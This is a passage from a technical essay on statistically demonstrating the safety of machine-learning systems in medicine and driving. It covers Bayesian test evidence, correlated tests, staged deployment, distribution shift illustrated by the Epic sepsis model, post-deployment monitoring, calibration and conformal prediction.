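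| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more test miles than the old one did. This is because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version was a hundred times safer than a human driver, but has said only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. If there are good reasons to hold the 90% belief about the new version directly, the assessor should state them and redo the calculation from that belief. Developers of medical software who retrain often will have to choose between these two approaches with every release.

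Old evidence is also of limited value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence only from 84% to 90%, and adding more of these would raise it little further.

### When the tests may be correlated

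All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. The previous section's correction for similar tests requires an estimate of their correlation, and an assessor who has seen no failures has little basis for making one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, instead treat the correlation as another unknown. The assessor states how confident they are that the tests are independent, and the method finds the worst case consistent with that confidence. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

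Their model has two unknown rates: how often the system fails overall, and how often one failure follows another. If the second rate is higher than the first, failures come in clusters. In the extreme case, every test in a run has the same result. Such a system might have an unacceptable failure rate and still pass any number of tests, because they all fell within a good stretch. A clinic might see a run of passes like this if all its test photographs came from one excellent camera, or if a fault in the marking program recorded every miss as a success.

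More failure-free tests can eventually lower confidence in a claim. Suppose an assessor wants to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, starts out 75% confident that it is at most 1 in 100,000, and sees a 1% chance that the tests are positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, the lowest confidence in the claim consistent with these beliefs rises to about 97.5% after 55,000 tests, then falls to 79% after 300,000. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 300,000 independent tests, so the assessor begins to suspect that the tests are correlated.

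Confidence falls partly because the method assumes the worst case, which places the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000. If the system might be fault-free, confidence does not fall, but it may never reach the target. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. If the assessor also gives a 10% probability that the tests are positively correlated, no run of successes can raise confidence above about 87.5%. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to reduce that 10% to below 4% by other means, such as checking how the test cases were generated.

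A few failures can help, because a mix of failures and successes rules out the most troublesome explanation, that the tests always give the same result. Confidence can then approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases the number of tests required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. The clinic should therefore vary the cameras, sites and staff in the test, and include some photographs that the software is known to misread, to check that the marking process records the errors.

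### Raising exposure in stages

Prior belief and feasible testing together may still not justify full use. One response is to start with limited use and expand it if the system operates safely. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose releasing a car when its expected safety is acceptable but still uncertain, provided that feedback from the road can be relied on to reduce the uncertainty aggressively.

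Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a conservative Bayesian version in 2022, which they call confidence bootstrapping. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they consider a practice of this kind inevitable because any claim of very high safety before release has a real chance of being wrong. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain that the method ties each stage to a lower bound on the chance of completing a limited future period without a failure.

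Suppose a hospital is 90% confident that a new system's dangerous failures are too rare to matter, and will say nothing about the other 10%. Before the first use, the worst-case chance of at least one failure is 10%, however few patients the hospital plans to treat. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the worst-case chances are:

| Size of the next stage | Worst-case chance of at least one failure |
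|---|---|
| 100 patients | 0.4% |
| 1,000 patients | 2.6% |
| 9,000 patients | 7.1% |

So the hospital can limit the risk of each stage by keeping the stage small compared with the record so far. If it doubles the total number of patients each time, it can expand quickly and still have a chance to stop before most patients have used the system.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how to keep a safety case up to date. In its example, an aircraft system has to disengage its machine learning component on demand. As engineers observe more demands, they update the probability that the system will do so, then use the new value to recalculate the risk for the whole system.

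Staging works only if the hospital finds failures before the next stage begins. A clinic may not discover a missed case until the patient's next annual photograph, so either each stage has to last at least a year or specialists have to recheck a sample of cleared patients straight away. Patients in the early stages also bear more of the risk than later patients, and the hospital should tell them so.

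### Logs that do not say which error occurred

The reliability of evidence from real use depends on the quality of the records. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. A false alarm makes the car brake needlessly, while a miss lets a dangerous manoeuvre go ahead. Their example log covers 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions, of which two were false alarms, two were misses and the rest were correct.

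Sorting errors in this way takes work because analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the monitor's intervention, usually by simulation. A simpler log might record only that the monitor made four errors. An assessor who wants to limit the total error rate might think this count is enough, especially with a method designed to be cautious.

Salako and Muhammad use the log only as an example of such data, but their theorems can apply to it. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor makes at most 1 error in 10,000 decisions, and believes that neither kind of error can be rarer than 1 in a million. The claim is that the total error rate is below 4.5 in 10,000.

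| What the log shows | Least favourable confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Four errors of unknown kind | 95% |
| Two false alarms and two misses | 95% |
| Four misses and no false alarms | under 1% |

The figure in the last row is so low because the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor whose errors are nearly all false alarms. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to produce four misses and no false alarms, so this record is strong evidence against the monitor being good. The calculation for errors of unknown kind does not cover this possibility, because it takes the worst case over priors but not over how the errors on the road might have divided between misses and false alarms.

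Salako and Muhammad's proposed remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible split of the errors and report the lowest result. If a log records only "four errors", the assessor would have to report under 1%, even if the real split was two and two. Recording the kind of each error would have taken far less effort than collecting enough further data to make up for this.

In the paper's scenarios, the type of error matters only after an error has occurred. If the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who takes the type into account needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two kinds of error, no amount of further evidence is enough. No monitor will have such a long record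 soon, and the results depend on the assumed minimum error rates, so the exact numbers are less useful than the warning that ignoring the type of error can make an assessor confident too soon. An assessor would face the same problem with a hospital log that lists "results overturned on review" without separating missed disease from needless referrals.

### Estimating the failure rate cell by cell

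Every method above relies on a prior belief that someone has to justify. Dong and colleagues offer their reliability model as a source for it. An ordinary accuracy test checks the software on one photograph and moves on. Their model also uses robustness evidence, which shows how often the software's answer becomes wrong when the input changes slightly. It has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that the right answer is the same throughout each cell.
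2. Estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell, by smoothing out the data already collected. This approximates the operational profile.
3. Pick random points in each cell and count how often the software gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by how often inputs fall in it, and add up the results.

If 90% of inputs fall in cells where the software is wrong 0.1% of the time, and 10% in cells where it is wrong 5% of the time, the failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.59%.

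Step 3 requires the right answer for each cell. If the cell contains a labelled example, Dong and colleagues use that label. If it contains examples with conflicting labels, they assume the software is always wrong there. Most cells contain no examples, and for these they take a majority vote of the software's own answers.

They tried the model on three artificial data sets in which each input is just a point in a square:

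| Data set | Cells | Error on test data | Average error over all cells | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where many inputs also fall, so weighting the cells by use raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%.

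The gap between the estimates and the test errors is harder to accept. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the robustness of these particular classifiers. But they also assume that the data represent real use, and if they do, the error on test data is already a fair estimate of the failure rate. For the sparse data, the model's estimate is about a tenth of the test error. The majority vote is a likely reason. If the software is wrong throughout an empty cell, the wrong answer wins the vote and is treated as correct, so the cell counts as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails in such regions and suggest paying people to label them.

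The published confidence bounds also look too tight. For the main example, the upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That bound matches the formula only if the figure published as the variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Photographs are much harder to handle than points in a square. Each of the underwater robot's camera images consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting each number's range in half would create too many cells to count. Dong and colleagues therefore train a neural network to summarise each image in eight numbers, estimate the operational profile from these summaries, and test robustness around a random sample of images. The sample can't cover every cell, and they account for the uncertainty this causes but ignore errors in the estimated profile and in the robustness tests.

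They also used the model to compare ways of training. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, made the robot's detector more reliable by their measure. For a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs, it reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. In the model, a loss that large can outweigh the gain in robustness, which a developer would miss by looking at robustness alone.

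For the retinal software, the assumption that each cell has only one right answer is especially hard to meet. A healthy photograph and one with a tiny haemorrhage may differ in only a few pixels, so the cells would have to be very small. The robot's summaries preserved the main objects and blurred the background, but a summary that blurred a haemorrhage would make a diseased eye look healthy. Dong and colleagues doubt that any equally rigorous method could make weaker assumptions. An assessor could still use their method to find where the retinal software is fragile, but it would be rash to rely on it for the 90% prior confidence that reduces the number of diseased patients needed from 299 to 83.

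## Whether test results hold in real use

The calculations so far assume that the test cases resemble the cases a system will handle in use. A confidence bound accounts for chance in the selection of test cases, but not for selecting them from the wrong population. Distribution shift is a difference between a system's test data and the data it receives in use.

### A change in the mix of cases

Suppose the retinal software gives the wrong answer for 1% of easy photographs and 10% of hard ones, such as those of patients with cataracts. In a clinic where 10% of photographs are hard, the overall error rate is

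0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

In a clinic with older patients, where 40% are hard, it is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

Both clinics use the same software. If the developer had found 190 errors in 10,000 photographs from the first clinic, the 95% interval for the error rate there would run from about 1.7% to 2.2%. Testing ten times as many photographs from the first clinic would narrow that interval around 1.9%, which would make the second clinic more confident in an error rate that is wrong for it.

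If the developer publishes the error rates for easy and hard photographs separately, the second clinic can count its own hard photographs and calculate the 4.6% overall error rate before it buys the software. This calculation is right only if the two rates are still 1% and 10% at that clinic, and they often change at a new hospital, along with the mix of easy and hard photographs.

### What changes, and what was wrong from the start

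Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, for example when a clinic buys a new camera. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same. In concept drift, the same input now requires a different answer, such as when a new guideline tells clinics to refer milder disease.

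Real changes rarely fit just one of these categories. A hospital where disease is more common than at the test site usually also sees more advanced disease, so sensitivity changes along with prevalence.

A test result can also be wrong even for the hospital that supplied the data. One cause is leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training. Suppose 20% of the diseased patients in a test also supplied photographs for training, and the software recognises their eyes and detects the disease in all of them. If it detects 90% of the others, its measured sensitivity is 92%. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. Testing elsewhere also helps expose software that has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of the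 disease.

Wrong reference labels are harder to find, because a test measures only agreement with the labels. Software that has learned the labellers' mistakes will score higher than software that is right.

### The Epic sepsis model

Most of these problems affected a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released it in 2018. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

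In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct. The model identified only 183 sepsis cases in which staff had not given antibiotics in time.

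The intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference from Epic's figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning, but had not made a mistake in its analysis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the model could raise its score because staff had already noticed the problem. This improves measured accuracy without giving anyone a useful warning.

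Other hospitals had similar results. The meta-analysis found a pooled area of 0.65, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

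Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score at which the model detects 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | Sensitivity if those cases count as missed |
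|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The comparison left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. Leaving them out is reasonable when comparing two models, but a hospital has to count them in its safety case. The threshold score needed for 60% sensitivity also varies so much between sites that one hospital could not safely copy another's. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

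The second version's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 encounters without showing staff the scores. For the same patients and scores, the area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions was used.

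The middle figure also overstates performance for patients admitted through the emergency department, who had about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. The area for these patients was only 0.75. The overall figure is higher because 68% of encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Few of them had sepsis, and they were easy to tell apart from the patients who did. The 0.75 is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants warnings about admitted patients.

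### Adding use outside the intended scope

A safety case can include some of this doubt in its failure rate. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, separate failures within the intended scope, which a test can measure, from use outside it. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so they assume that the system always fails there. If *t* is the upper bound on the failure rate from the test and *s* is the share of uses outside the scope, then

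failure rate ≤ *t*(1 − *s*) + *s*.

One example is a component that recognises stop signs on German public roads and may miss at most 0.2% of them. About 0.05% of uses are expected to fall outside its intended scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France or Germany has changed the design of its signs. If every such use counts as a failure, the test has to show a failure rate within the scope of at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.15%.

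Safeguards during operation can restore some of this allowance. Kläs and colleagues add a monitor that catches at least 30% of the component's failures and a satellite position check that detects nearly all driving abroad. They assume that driving abroad makes up half of the use outside the scope. Wrong labels reduce the allowance again. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, each wrong label could, in the worst case, hide a failure.

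| What the calculation includes | Failure rate the test may show | The same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor that catches 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| A position check as well | 0.25% | 0.15% |

In a test of 100,000 images at 99.99% confidence, the component must have fewer than 149 misses if the labels are perfect, but fewer than 64 if 0.1% of them are wrong, even before accounting for any use outside the scope.

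The 0.05% is less certain than the test results because it comes partly from expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues also keep the 99.99% confidence level after combining two bounds, one for the component and one for the monitor. This hardly matters at 99.99%, but a developer who used 95% for each bound could claim only 90% confidence in the combination.

The retinal software is allowed to miss at most 1% of diseased patients. If clinics photograph 0.5% of those patients with an unapproved camera, and all of them are counted as missed, the software can miss only about 0.5% of the rest. The developer then needs to test about 595 diseased patients without a miss, instead of 299. If clinics photograph 1% or more with an unapproved camera, no test result can show that the software meets the limit. It would be much cheaper for the software to read the camera model from the image file and refuse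 images from unapproved cameras. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but doubt that a safety case can include their benefit in its calculations, since nobody can measure how many such inputs they miss.

### Estimating each situation separately

The scope calculation still uses one failure rate for everything inside the scope. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) instead divides the operating conditions into situations, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and keeps a separate estimate for each. Each estimate starts with the uniform Beta(1, 1) prior and is updated as in the previous section. If the system cannot determine which situation it is in, the method divides the evidence between the possible situations. For example, a failure that has an 80% chance of having happened in rain adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain estimate and 0.2 to the estimate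 for the other situation.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a neural network that detects people in images from car cameras.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% |

The overall figure seems very precise because it rests on so many observations, but it is almost no guide to performance in fog at dawn, where the network detected 5 people out of 22 (the prior raises the estimate from 23% to 25%). Herd and colleagues treat this mainly as a situation that needs more data, which seems too generous. The 95% interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 10% to 43%, so the network is very probably much worse in fog, unless the 22 people came from only a few unusual images.

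CUBICS can also combine its estimates for each situation, weighted by how often the situation occurs. On the original data, this gives the same 65.3% but with about 21 times as much uncertainty by the method's own measure, because some situations have little data. The separate estimates become more useful when a fleet moves to a foggier city, because the developer can change the weights without repeating the test.

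Someone has to choose the situations for CUBICS, and it gives no estimate for a situation that nobody thought of. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024, most of them with hardly any data. CUBICS never discounts old observations, so its estimates can become out of date if performance changes.

### Monitoring without the right answers

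Conditions keep changing after release, so hospitals have to keep measuring a tool's performance. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for this. They propose separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount.

A clinic can answer the first question without diagnoses by tracking patients' ages, camera models, image brightness and the share of photographs the software flags. But a change in the data may be harmless, and a serious loss of performance may barely affect these measures. In the test of 1,000 patients described earlier, the software flagged 11.4%. If its sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%, it would flag 10.8%. A slight fall in the share of patients with the disease would have the same effect.

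The clinic needs diagnoses to measure the software's performance. Specialists see flagged patients within weeks, so the clinic soon knows how many alarms were false. To find missed cases within the year, specialists have to recheck a random sample of the patients the software cleared. In the test, only about 1 in 295 cleared patients had disease.

When a model predicts something preventable, even complete records can understate its accuracy, and they understate it more as doctors prevent more of the cases it warns about. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the model warns about 80 of them. Doctors treat those 80 early and prevent half of the cases. The records then show 60 cases of sepsis, 40 of them with a warning, so sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%.

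*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) found in simulations that this effect could make measured sensitivity about 40% lower than its true value. The paper's correction estimates how many cases the warnings prevented and adds them back. It worked well in the simulations, but in a real hospital it depends on a good estimate of how well the treatment works and on the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced who received it. Hospitals could avoid the problem by withholding warnings for randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to justify once the warnings are part of normal care.

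A model's alerts can also make it look better than it is. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert may lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis.

### How an alarm works and how many cases it needs

Once a clinic has reliable diagnoses, it needs a rule for deciding when a run of misses is more than bad luck. A common choice is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used one to track the sensitivity of mammography software over successive batches of images. After each batch, the chart updates a running total:

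*S*ᵢ = min(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *m*ᵢ − *μ* + *k*).

Here *m*ᵢ is the sensitivity in the batch, *μ* is the expected sensitivity, and *k* is a small shortfall that the chart ignores. Good batches raise the total towards zero but never above it, so a long good record cannot hide a recent decline. The chart raises an alarm when the total falls below −*h*. Kundu and colleagues set *h* at four standard deviations of the batch results.

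A sequential probability ratio test works in a similar way, but multiplies likelihood ratios. To compare a sensitivity of 85% with the expected 95%, each miss multiplies the ratio by 0.15/0.05, or 3, and each detection multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. It takes about ten detections to offset one miss. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends both methods for audited cases, and notes that statisticians have applied the ratio test retrospectively to the death records of Harold Shipman's patients, many of whom the British doctor had murdered.

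A simple monitoring chart adds 10 points for each diseased patient the model misses and subtracts 1 for each one it detects. The total never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds at 30 points. Three misses in a row trigger the alarm, as do four misses among 14 diseased patients.

| True sensitivity | Average number of diseased patients before an alarm | People screened, if 6% have the disease | People screened, if 1% have the disease |
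|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as expected | 679 (a false alarm) | 11,300 | 67,900 |
| 90% | 90 | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| 85% | 39 | 650 | 3,900 |
| 80% | 24 | 400 | 2,400 |

These figures assume that specialists recheck everyone the software clears. If they recheck one in ten, an alarm takes roughly ten times as long.

Small changes in very good software are much harder to notice. A fall in sensitivity from 99% to 98% doubles the number of missed patients. A single statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting this fall needs about 900 patients with the disease, which means screening 90,000 people where 1% have it. So a small clinic has to pool its results with others to monitor such software.

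A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. *KAISEN* (2026) reports that, in simulations of risk models for 16 diseases, a threshold of four standard deviations detected 41 of 48 shifts, with 59 false alarms. Doubling the threshold reduced the false alarms to 11 and still detected 38 shifts. The higher threshold seems better, since staff who get about three false alarms for every two real ones are likely to stop investigating.

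The hospital should also decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. An example plan in *SMART* requires a quarterly review and a new validation if prevalence changes by more than 10% or the area under the curve falls below 0.72. The plan is clear but ignores sample size, so a small hospital could cross either limit by chance in one quarter.

### What survives an update

The usual remedy for falling performance is retraining, which creates a new model. The old model's error counts do not apply to it, but much of the other evidence does. If the software's task is the same, the hazard analysis, the measured prevalence and the procedure for establishing diagnoses still hold. Evidence about how staff use the output is less certain to apply, because a grader who has learned where the old version tends to fail may look in the wrong places for the new one's mistakes.

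The old test photographs also remain useful. If the two versions disagree on 20 of 10,000 photographs, specialists can tell which version is more accurate on that set by examining only those 20, since both are right or both are wrong on all the others. But a test set becomes less trustworthy each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 candidate models each have a true sensitivity of 95% and make independent errors. The chance that at least one detects all 60 diseased patients in a test is about 61%, and the developer would probably choose that model and report a sensitivity of 100%.

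In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain changes authorised in advance. The FDA issued its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA's summary of the reissued guidance (2025) lists three parts of a plan: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

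For the retinal software, a plan might allow retraining on new photographs from the same kind of patients, or adding support for another camera. The 2024 text gives both as examples of suitable changes, but the plan could not change the device's intended use. The maker has to set the pass criteria in advance and keep the test data away from the developers. If a retrained version fails a criterion, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

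The 2024 text also allows plans under which the software adapts to each site. The second Epic model shows why a hospital might want this, but adapting the software to each site greatly increases the testing required. If 100 hospitals each retrain the software, they have 100 models, and a test at one hospital does not establish the error rate at another. Few hospitals could find 299 patients with the disease to test each update.

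The pass criteria should be fixed values, such as a lower bound of 99% for sensitivity. If they were set relative to the previous version, performance could decline gradually over successive versions, as it can across a chain of devices that are each judged substantially equivalent to the one before.

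## Confidence scores for individual cases

The error rates in the previous sections describe a system's performance over many patients. If a clinic uses the confidence scores of individual outputs to refer doubtful cases to a person, the safety case can use a lower error rate for the software, because that rate covers only the cases that are not referred. This works only if low scores identify the likely errors and people handle the referred cases well enough.

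### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the verdicts with a score of 0.80 are right. Suppose the retinal software, which was right for 940 of 1,000 patients, gave each verdict one of three scores.

| Confidence score | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 686 | 98% | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 0.05 |
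| 0.80 | 100 | 74 | 74% | 0.06 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each row:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.023.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A right verdict with a confidence score of 0.99 contributes 0.01², and a wrong one with the same score contributes 0.99². The Brier score here is 0.0519, and a perfect model would get 0.

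Scores take many values, so an analyst has to group them to calculate the expected calibration error, and the result depends on the grouping. Suppose 100 verdicts score 0.81 and are right 99% of the time, while another 100 score 0.99 and are right 81% of the time. If all 200 fall in the same group, the average score and the accuracy are both 90%, so the calculated error is zero even though each set of scores is off by 18 percentage points. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) therefore prefer a plot of observed frequencies against scores, with confidence intervals, to any single summary.

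Confidence scores can be calibrated and still be useless for telling cases apart. If the software gave every verdict a score of 0.94, its ECE would be 0, but the clinic could not use the scores to choose whom to refer. Its Brier score would get worse, rising from 0.0519 to 0.0564. Van Calster and colleagues describe a scaled Brier score, on which 0% means no better than such a constant score and 100% means perfect. The software in the table gets 1 − 0.0519/0.0564, or 8%.

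A model can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data from 894 women, its area under the ROC curve was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery above a probability of 10%, so some women whose true risk was above that threshold could have received an estimate below it. A developer can correct this fairly easily by rescaling the probabilities with local data, which doesn't change the order of the patients. If a model gives everyone the same score, however, rescaling cannot make it distinguish between high-risk and low-risk patients.

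Scores that are calibrated on average can also be seriously wrong for a subgroup. Suppose a tenth of the patients whose verdicts score 0.90 have dark irises, and the verdicts are right for 72% of them and 92% of the others. Overall, 90% of the verdicts are right, so the scores look calibrated, but patients with dark irises get nearly three times as many wrong verdicts as their scores imply. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that when calibration is uneven, relying on a model's abstentions can be harmful for under-represented conditions, even if the overall calibration error looks small.

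### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the usual procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose the retinal software grades disease as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, and gives each grade a confidence score.

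1. The developer sets aside 999 diagnosed photographs that the software did not see in training.
2. For each photograph, the developer subtracts the software's score for the correct grade from 1. The result is close to 0 if the software was confidently right and close to 1 if it was confidently wrong.
3. The developer sorts the 999 results and takes the one at position (999 + 1) × 0.95, which is the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
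4. For each new photograph, the software outputs every grade with a score of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

If a new photograph gets scores of 0.02, 0.08, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05, the output is "moderate or severe". A clearer photograph would usually get a single grade.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right grade with a probability of at least 95% if the new photograph is exchangeable with the 999, which means that all orderings of the 1,000 photographs are equally probable. The new photograph's result is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 950 places 95% of the time. This holds even if the software is very bad, but the sets will then be large. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 999 photographs, the true coverage will usually be between about 93.5% and 96.5%.

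The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. Overall coverage can be 95% even if it is only 70% for a tenth of patients, provided it is 97.8% for the rest (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 97.8% ≈ 95%). *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports this pattern in a collection of skin images. The sets met the overall target, but they contained the right answer too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than necessary for harmless moles.

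A developer can calibrate separately for each disease or group of patients, but this requires enough cases of each. With 19 cases of a rare disease, the cut-off for 95% coverage is the largest of the 19 results, and there is a 5% chance that the true coverage is below about 85%.

Exchangeability often fails at a new hospital. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) calibrated retinal software on photographs from one Indian source and tested it on another. With a target of 90%, coverage was 91% to 96% on new photographs from the first source, depending on the network and method, but only 66% to 86% on the second. Coverage was lowest for severe disease. One network's sets contained the right grade for only 30% of those patients with the simplest method, and for 71% with a method that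 restricts each set to adjacent grades. The ECE did not consistently rise when coverage fell, so a clinic could not have relied on it as a warning. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the target coverage in a similar experiment by recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new sites, which is feasible for common diseases but expensive to repeat at every hospital.

Conformal prediction is less useful for yes-or-no questions, where a set containing both answers shows only that the prediction is uncertain. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that software could meet a 90% target by giving both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%, even though it would be wrong whenever it gave only one answer. A safety case that relies on the software's single answers therefore needs a separate estimate of how often those are wrong.

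### Referring doubtful cases

That estimate depends on how many cases the software refers to a person. For the 1,000 patients in the calibration table, the clinic could refer nobody, the 100 with a score of 0.80, or all 300 with a score below 0.99.

| Patients referred | Errors among patients kept | Error rate on patients kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6.0% |
| 10% | 34 | 3.8% |
| 30% | 14 | 2.0% |

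A developer who reported only the last column could improve its figures by referring more patients, so the safety case also has to state the share referred and what happens to those patients. The software was wrong about 46 of the 300 patients with lower scores, or 15%. If the clinicians who take over are wrong more often than that, referral increases the total number of errors. That might happen, because these are hard cases, and *OmniMed-Jev* cites a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when told that a model had abstained than when they had no model.

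The type of error matters here too. The 60 errors in the original test were 57 needless referrals and 3 missed cases of disease. All three missed cases could be among the 14 errors that remain at a score of 0.99. The software would then be no better at finding disease, even though its error rate fell from 6% to 2%. The developer should therefore measure sensitivity on the patients kept, using a threshold fixed before the test. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer still needs 299 diseased patients whom the software keeps, without a miss among them. If the software keeps 70% of diseased patients, the developer has to recruit about 430 diseased patients.

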